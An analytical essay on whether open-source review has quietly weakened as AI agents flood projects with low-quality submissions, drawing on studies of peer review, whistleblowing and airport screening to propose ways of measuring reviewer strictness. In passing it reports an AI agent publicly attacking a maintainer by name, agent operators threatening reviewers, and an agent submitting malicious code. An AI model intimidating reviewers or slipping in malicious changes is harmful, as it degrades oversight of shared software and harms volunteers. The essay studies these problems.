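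No one has counted reviewers across open source before and after AI agents arrived, so it is hard to say whether the total has fallen. Bassi and other GNOME volunteers stepped back, and several Python groups took a year off. But projects lose people every year, and a departure attracts more attention if it comes with a blog post about AI. New maintainers have presumably joined elsewhere without anyone writing about it.

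It is easier to show that some teams have too few people. GNOME's volunteers check every extension (a small add-on for the desktop) by hand before publishing it. It's FOSS's *AI Slop Keeps Flooding GNOME Extensions* describes a review process that had been under strain for months, despite the team's rule against AI-made extensions that their developers couldn't explain. The rule gave reviewers grounds to reject such extensions, but they still had to look at each one. In October the team appealed for help in Rahmatzadeh (2026), *Call for Volunteers to Help GNOME Extensions Team*.

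The rules have become stricter, and strangers find it harder to get a change accepted. Some projects probably have fewer people available to apply the rules than before, but there is no evidence of a general decline. It is not known whether the average reviewer now rejects a larger share of bad work.

### Workload or fear?

Workload explains the known departures better than fear of AI agents does. Afroz and colleagues sorted complaints from blogs, forum threads and emails into six themes. The largest was the volume of submissions, with 77 passages. Another 19 passages were about exhaustion and burnout, and 33 were about projects closing their doors in response. None of the six themes was about threats or retaliation.

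In the study of pull requests labelled as slop, Raskin and colleagues found that only 4.1% of contributors protested, or about 73 cases. Most forms of protest were mild, such as questioning the decision, denying AI use or asking the maintainer to reopen the request, but some contributors lashed out. The researchers looked only at the pull requests, so they would have missed private threats or attacks on blogs. At a 4.1% protest rate, a maintainer who closes 50 such requests a year has 50 submissions to deal with but can expect only about two protests.

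The workload explanation also has a weakness. In 2025, the 294 projects received about 520 more pull requests per week than the model projected. That is fewer than two extra per project, probably too few to exhaust reviewers on their own. But the average understates the increase at the busiest projects. Kibana, Elastic's data tool, went from 364 pull requests a week in 2024 to 545 in 2025. The number of pull requests labelled as slop also rose mainly in 2026, after those records end.

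The type of work probably matters as well as the amount, because AI-made submissions take away the pleasure of teaching beginners. One reviewer in the discussions that Afroz and colleagues collected wrote, "But now it feels like we are doing free work for robots." Bassi found the whole subject boring and infuriating.

Fear could still be more common than it appears in these sources. The researchers searched for discussions of low-quality AI work, so they were unlikely to find people talking about threats. Frightened maintainers may also say they are burnt out instead, or stop answering. But there is only one clear case of an agent attacking a maintainer by name, and that maintainer was still at work a month later, so there is little reason to think that many people have left out of fear.

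A heavy workload can make fear of reprisal more likely to drive maintainers out, because an overworked maintainer will put up with less. If agents attacked maintainers more often, the targets would be people already closer to quitting, and their departures might look like ordinary burnout.

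## Could review get weaker without anyone noticing?

Review could get much weaker without changing the rejection rate, which is the figure a project can most easily check. Some of the damage would become visible later, and a project could measure the decline by rechecking old decisions or testing its reviewers. But overworked maintainers don't have time for these checks.

### Why the rejection rate misleads

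Suppose a group of projects receives 1,000 submissions in a year, of which 400 are bad. The reviewers reject 80% of the bad ones and wrongly reject 10% of the good ones. A few years later, 550 of the 1,000 submissions are bad, and the reviewers reject only 60% of them while still wrongly rejecting 10% of the good ones.

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Bad submissions | 400 | 550 |
| Bad ones rejected | 320 | 330 |
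| Good ones rejected | 60 | 45 |
| All rejections | 380 | 375 |
| Bad ones accepted | 80 | 220 |
| Bad share of accepted work | 13% | 35% |

The rejection rate has barely moved, from 38% to 37.5%, yet the projects now accept nearly three times as much bad work. The rate held steady because reviewers catch a smaller share of the bad submissions but receive more of them.

The two changes could easily happen together. If agents submit more poor work, reviewers have more to reject and can expect more reprisals, and they also have less time for each submission.

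The rejection rate depends on the share of submissions that are bad (b), the reviewers' strictness (s) and their false rejection rate (f):

rejection rate = b × s + (1 − b) × f

A project usually knows only its overall rejection rate. If its reviewers reject 37.5% of all submissions and 10% of the good ones, their strictness depends on how many submissions are bad. They reject 79% of the bad submissions if 40% of all submissions are bad, but 56% if 60% are. The fall in merge rates for one-time contributors in 2025 therefore doesn't show whether reviewers became stricter.

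### Bad work often surfaces later

In the example, users would get 140 more bad changes a year, and some users would complain. A change that crashes a program soon leads to bug reports, and the pull request shows who approved it.

Open projects also have readers who aren't reviewers. Andres Freund didn't maintain XZ Utils, but he found the backdoor in it, and a bystander flagged the malicious code that AISI's agent submitted in July. If the problem had been in a company's private code, or in an audit report that few people see, outsiders wouldn't have had the chance to spot it.

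Outsiders catch reviewers' mistakes in science too. *COMPare* checked every clinical trial that five leading medical journals published in six weeks of late 2015. The team compared the results each trial reported with the reporting plans its researchers had made before it began. They found 58 misreported trials and wrote to the journals to correct them. *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science* points to many published findings in medicine, psychology and the social sciences that other researchers have failed to reproduce.

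So bad work doesn't stay hidden forever. But reviewers at five of the best medical journals had let those 58 trials through, and a team found the errors because it went looking for them and could compare the trials with their original plans, which most code changes don't have.

Some bad changes are also much harder to find. An attacker designs a backdoor to stay hidden. Code that works but is hard to maintain wastes a little of somebody's time every month, and nobody files a bug report about it. An agent that takes a task meant for newcomers leaves no fault in the software.

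If users discovered a quarter of the bad changes within a year, they would find 20 in the earlier year and 55 in the later one, and anyone keeping count would see the increase. But the count could also rise because more people were looking for bugs, or stay low because a small library had few readers. The increase would also show up late, perhaps after the strict reviewers had left.

### Rechecking old decisions

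To look for faults before users find them, a project could pick 100 accepted changes at random from each year and ask an experienced reviewer to judge them again. In the example, the reviewer would find about 13 bad changes from the earlier year and 35 from the later one, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

Part of that rise comes from worse submissions. To separate this from the effect of weaker review, the project also has to recheck some of the changes it rejected. In the later year, 330 of the 375 rejected changes were bad (about 88%), as were 220 of the 625 accepted ones (about 35%). The reviewers therefore caught 330 of 550 bad submissions, a strictness of 60%. If they had still caught 80%, they would have let in 110 bad submissions, and 21% of the accepted work would have been bad.

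Rechecking past decisions is the easiest test to defend because it doesn't require deceiving reviewers. It works only if the person rechecking is better at spotting bad work than the original reviewers were, or at least has more time. A project whose strict members have all left may have no such person. The checker also shouldn't know the original decision, which is hard to ensure on a public site where anyone can look it up.

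### Finding the cause

If a project can estimate each reviewer's strictness, it can work out how much of a decline came from people leaving, joining or softening. Melitz and Polanec (2015), in *Dynamic Olley-Pakes productivity decomposition with entry and exit*, developed a suitable method to explain why an industry becomes more productive. Its existing firms may improve, or better firms may open and worse ones close. The same arithmetic works for reviewers:

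change in average strictness = change among stayers + l × (stayers' earlier strictness − leavers' strictness) + e × (joiners' strictness − stayers' later strictness)

Here l is the share of reviewers who left, and e is the share of the later group who joined. This assumes everyone handles the same number of submissions. If they don't, l and e are the shares of decisions made by those who left and those who joined.

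Suppose a fifth of the reviewers leave and new ones replace them. Those who stay become slightly less strict, from 0.70 to 0.66. The leavers had a strictness of 0.85, and the joiners have 0.60. The group's average falls from 0.730 to 0.648, or by 0.082, which splits up as follows:

| Source of the fall | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Stayers (softening) | 0.70 − 0.66 | 0.040 |
| Leavers (attrition) | 0.2 × (0.85 − 0.70) | 0.030 |
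| Joiners (entry) | 0.2 × (0.66 − 0.60) | 0.012 |
| Total | | 0.082 |

If the reviewers who left had stayed and softened as much as everyone else, the average would still have fallen by 0.040. Keeping strict reviewers could therefore have prevented only about half of the decline.

The formula compares leavers with the stayers as they were before, and joiners with the stayers as they are now. Older methods compare everyone with a single benchmark, such as the group's original average of 0.730. With that benchmark, the joiners would account for 0.026 of the fall, more than twice as much as under this formula, because they would be measured against a standard that the stayers no longer met. Melitz and Polanec found that in Slovenian manufacturing between 1995 and 2000, this kind of error distorted the measured effect of firms opening and closing by up to 10 percentage points of productivity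 growth.

Their method can also detect submissions drifting to lenient reviewers. Suppose half of the stayers have a strictness of 0.80 and half have 0.60, so that they average 0.70 when they share the work equally. If the stricter half handle only 30% of the stayers' submissions, the average falls to 0.66 even though no reviewer has changed. To distinguish this drift from reviewers becoming more lenient, Melitz and Polanec also calculate the simple average, which counts each firm equally whatever its size. The cause is drift if the stayers' simple average is still 0.70, and more lenient reviewing if it has also fallen to 0.66.

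The breakdown can't show why reviewers left. A strict reviewer who quit after a smear adds the same amount to the attrition line as one who quit to look after a baby. The breakdown also omits people who decided not to volunteer. If reprisals hadn't put off the strictest candidates, the joiners might have averaged 0.80, but the formula uses only their actual average of 0.60.

### When nobody complains

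A survey of current maintainers would miss anyone who had already left for fear of reprisal. Researchers could also write to former maintainers, whose names usually remain in a project's history, but they couldn't find the people who never volunteered for the same reason.

Complaints are also an unreliable guide, because fewer reports can mean more intimidation. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) shows why. In its model, someone in charge relies on a witness to report misbehaviour, and the wrongdoer can threaten to punish the witness if anyone intervenes.

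If a project blocks an operator when, and only when, a reviewer reports a threat, a blocked operator knows that the reviewer reported it. The operator can say, "If my account gets blocked, I'll publish," which gives the reviewer a good reason to keep quiet. The threat may then work without the operator publishing anything, leaving no report and no visible reprisal.

Suppose agents make 100 threats in one year and reviewers report half of them. The next year agents make 200 threats, but reviewers are more frightened and report only 15%. Reports fall from 50 to 30 even though threats have doubled.

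Chassang and Padró i Miquel conclude that the person in charge must respond less predictably. A project could investigate some accounts at random as well as the ones reviewers report, and sometimes take no action after a report. An operator who got blocked then couldn't be sure anyone had complained. But some genuine complaints would go unanswered.

Reports can also rise without any increase in wrongdoing. Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators’ Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, studied press releases from the American workplace safety regulator about sites that had broken its rules. After a press release, whistleblower tips rose by about 15% at nearby sites in the same industry. The rise was larger when the press release mentioned the regulator's whistleblowing programme, so at least part of it probably came from people being more willing to report.

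That finding is somewhat reassuring about AI agents. The wide publicity around the attack on Scott Shambaugh should have encouraged other maintainers with similar stories to come forward, yet his is still the only clear case. But maintainers have no regulator to tip off, and publicity about an attack can also frighten people out of coming forward.

### Making it safer to answer

Researchers can get more honest answers by making it impossible to tell who complained. Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, tried this in a phone survey of 2,245 workers at two Bangladeshi clothing factories. They asked workers whether their supervisor had threatened, physically harmed or sexually harassed them in the past year.

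The survey system recorded some workers' yes-or-no answers as given. For others, it automatically recorded about one in five "no" answers as "yes", and the interviewer explained this beforehand. A worker in the second group who said yes could later deny it, because many who said no were also recorded as "yes".

The researchers could still work out the true total. Suppose the system marks 200 out of 1,000 answers as "yes" whatever people say, and records the other 800 correctly. If it records 216 yeses in total, 16 of those 800 people said yes, or 2%. Anyone who stole the list would find 216 names and be unable to tell which 20 or so had really complained.

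The method had a large effect. The increases in the table come from J-PAL's summary of the experiment, *A Safer Monitoring Tool to Help Workers Report Harassment in Bangladesh*.

| | Said yes when asked directly | Increase with the safer method |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 4.5 points |
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 4.4 points |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 4.8 points |

Reports of physical harassment almost quadrupled. The direct questions had evidently missed most of the serious cases but only about a third of the threats. Reporting changed little when interviewers chatted with workers first to build trust, or when they avoided asking which team workers belonged to. An ordinary promise of anonymity may therefore not be enough to get frightened maintainers to talk.

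An older technique asks people to roll a die in private and say yes if it lands on certain numbers. Boudreau and colleagues argue that this works badly because nervous people say no whatever they roll, which makes a yes incriminating again. In their method, the system switches some answers itself, so people can't undo it, but they have to trust that it works as described.

Interviewers also told workers that the system made it safe to report a problem, and some workers may have responded to that reassurance without understanding the explanation. The researchers reached only 63% of the people they tried to survey, mostly because they couldn't get through by phone. They also chose workers from the factories' current staff lists, which left out anyone who had quit over harassment.

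In teams where at least one surveyed worker reported threats, a second worker also reported them only 17% of the time. For sexual harassment, the figure was 8%. An employer who waited for two people to complain about the same supervisor would miss most cases. A project that dismissed a maintainer's account because nobody else reported anything similar could make the same mistake.

Foundations that support open source could use this method to ask current and former maintainers about threats from AI agents. Such a survey would measure intimidation, but not whether reviewers had let more bad work through.

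### Planting errors

Researchers can measure strictness directly by giving reviewers work with known flaws. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) did this at the *BMJ*, a medical journal, in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*. They disguised three published papers and inserted nine major and five minor errors into each. About 600 reviewers agreed to take part, and some received training after the first paper.

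*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), a later analysis of the same trial, reports that reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Training made only a small difference.

These numbers look bad, but a reviewer can be strict without listing every error. Times Higher Education published a letter from someone who had unknowingly reviewed a planted paper for the *BMJ*. The reviewer had called it unpublishable, named three fatal flaws and offered to look for more if the editors wanted. This review would score poorly on a count of errors found, although the reviewer made the right decision.

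The recommendations are a better measure of strictness. All the papers were bad enough that reviewers should have rejected them. Among reviewers who received no training, 76% recommended rejecting the second paper and 74% the third. But the trial couldn't measure how often reviewers reject sound papers, so a good test has to include those as well.

The trial also provides rare evidence on how strict dropouts are. Schroter and colleagues found that reviewers who stopped after the first paper had caught fewer major errors than those who continued (2.11 against 2.67) and had recommended rejection less often (58% against 70%). So the more lenient reviewers left, the opposite of what we would expect if fear of reprisals drove out strict ones. These reviewers were leaving an unpaid study, though, and nobody had threatened them. Anyone tracking the group's average would have seen it rise even though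 no individual had improved.

Reviewers can also get worse for reasons unrelated to threats. *Why training and specialization is needed for peer review* cites evidence that their performance declines over time. If tests with planted errors revealed a decline among maintainers, fear might not be the cause. One way to check would be to compare reviewers whom agents had attacked with similar reviewers they had not attacked, using tests from before and after the attacks.

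Small projects couldn't run enough tests to learn much. Researchers would need roughly 80 planted bad changes in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in strictness from 80% to 60%. They would need about 500 to detect the smaller fall, from 73% to 65%, in the example of stayers, leavers and joiners. A hundred projects could take five each, but the result would describe the whole group and not any single project.

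### Covert tests at airports

Airport screeners hardly ever see a real bomb, so their mistakes seldom come to light on their own. Undercover testers therefore try to carry fake weapons through security. In American tests in 2017, the failure rate was around 80%, according to an ABC News source cited by Fortune (2017). IFSEC Global reports a rate of 95% in similar tests two years earlier. Some of these failures came from faulty equipment or poor procedures rather than lenient screeners.

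How testers run a test affects the result. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019), a report by the US Congress's auditors, compared tests run by local airport staff with the same kind of test run by teams from headquarters. The auditors used about 12,000 tests from the 2017 financial year and 3,600 from the first half of the 2018 financial year. At passenger checkpoints, screeners did consistently better when local staff ran the test.

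The likely reason is that the screeners knew they were being tested. At one airport, the official in charge of the tests routinely stood at the checkpoint during them. A screener at another airport said colleagues often recognised a test because the officials always used the same bag.

A separate team of inspectors took more care. They chose airports at random, told the local security director about the tests only just before they began, tested several checkpoints at once and left after the first round. They also threw out results from screeners who had seen the same test item before.

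Maintainers would probably recognise a clumsy test too. A flawed change written in a colleague's usual style but submitted from a brand-new account would fool few people, and the project would overestimate how strict its reviewers are. To compare one year with another, a project would also need new test changes of about the same difficulty each time, since maintainers would remember the old ones.

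Weaknesses can go unrepaired even after inspectors find them. The inspectors had submitted nine vulnerabilities to the security agency's own repair process since 2015, but by September 2018 the agency had formally resolved none of them.

Airports also test screeners in a way that can't let anything dangerous through. Software adds pictures of guns, knives or bombs to the X-ray images of ordinary bags, as *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains. Many countries require this, and airports use the results to identify screeners who miss too many of them. The images sometimes look unrealistic, which could make the test less useful.

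A code-hosting site could do something similar by showing a reviewer a flawed change that the site would refuse to merge. The site could then test reviewers regularly without risk to the software. But the reviewer would still spend an hour on a change that nobody needed.

### Giving reviewers random cases

If a project assigns submissions at random, it can learn something about its reviewers without planting anything. Over time, each reviewer receives about the same mix of good and bad work, so a lasting difference in their rejection rates must come from the reviewers.

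Those differences can be large. *Open science and modified funding lotteries* cites many studies in which reviewers of grants, conference papers and journal articles agreed only weakly, so whether a paper is accepted might depend on who reviews it.

But a difference in rejection rates doesn't show which reviewer is right. Ana and her careless colleague in the earlier example refused the same number of pull requests, but Ana let in 2 bad changes while her colleague let in 20. If the project assigned pull requests at random and later counted the faults that resulted from each reviewer's decisions, it would find about ten times as many from the colleague.

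Unless submissions are assigned at random, this comparison could be badly unfair. Ana, as the most experienced reviewer, might take the hardest submissions and so let in more faults than someone who only approves spelling corrections.

Random assignment is less useful for spotting a decline that affects every reviewer. If they all soften by the same amount, the gaps between their rejection rates don't change. The project would then need to recheck old decisions or plant errors to detect the decline.

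### Consent

In 2021 the maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, learned that university researchers had sent them deliberately flawed changes without their consent, to test whether they would catch the flaws. The maintainers were furious. They stopped accepting the university's contributions for a time and rechecked its earlier ones. The researchers apologised and withdrew their paper.

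The maintainers' objection is understandable. The experiment used volunteers' time, and a mistake could have put flawed code on a huge number of computers. Maintainers also rely on some trust in contributors, and rechecking a whole university's past work is tedious.

Reviewers who are asked to consent to a test may try harder because they know about it. The *BMJ* reviewers in the 2004 trial knew which papers belonged to the study, so they may have been more careful than usual. Schroter and colleagues thought the reviewers might equally have made less effort because the task was artificial.

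A reasonable compromise is to ask for general consent in advance and not say when the tests will come. The *BMJ* now tells every author and reviewer that it does research on its review process, and lets them opt out (Rohmann, Wülk and colleagues, 2026, *Effectiveness of the researcher-led “Peerspectives” peer review training course on review quality*). An open-source project could put a similar notice in its guide for maintainers. Someone who knows about each test should also be able to stop a planted change before it reaches users.

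However, the reviewers who opt out may differ from the rest. In the trial by Schroter and colleagues, only 48% of the reviewers considered were eligible and agreed to take part. If careless reviewers are more likely to refuse, the test will make the group look stricter than it is. If reviewers who have had trouble with agents refuse because they are tired of strangers with hidden motives, the test will miss the people who are most important to include.

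An experiment on fear itself would be harder to justify because it would mean frightening volunteers on purpose. Researchers could measure directly whether fear makes reviewers more lenient by submitting the same flawed change from a polite account and from one that had already published attacks on maintainers. Consenting participants could instead review the changes in a simulated project, but they may not fear an attack they know isn't real.

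The results also need protection. An operator who could see each reviewer's score would know which reviewers to send bad work to, and an angry contributor could use a low score to embarrass a reviewer. The American government classifies the detection rates from its covert airport tests. An open-source project could publish its average and keep the individual scores private, but in a project with two maintainers, each could work out the other's score from the average and their own.
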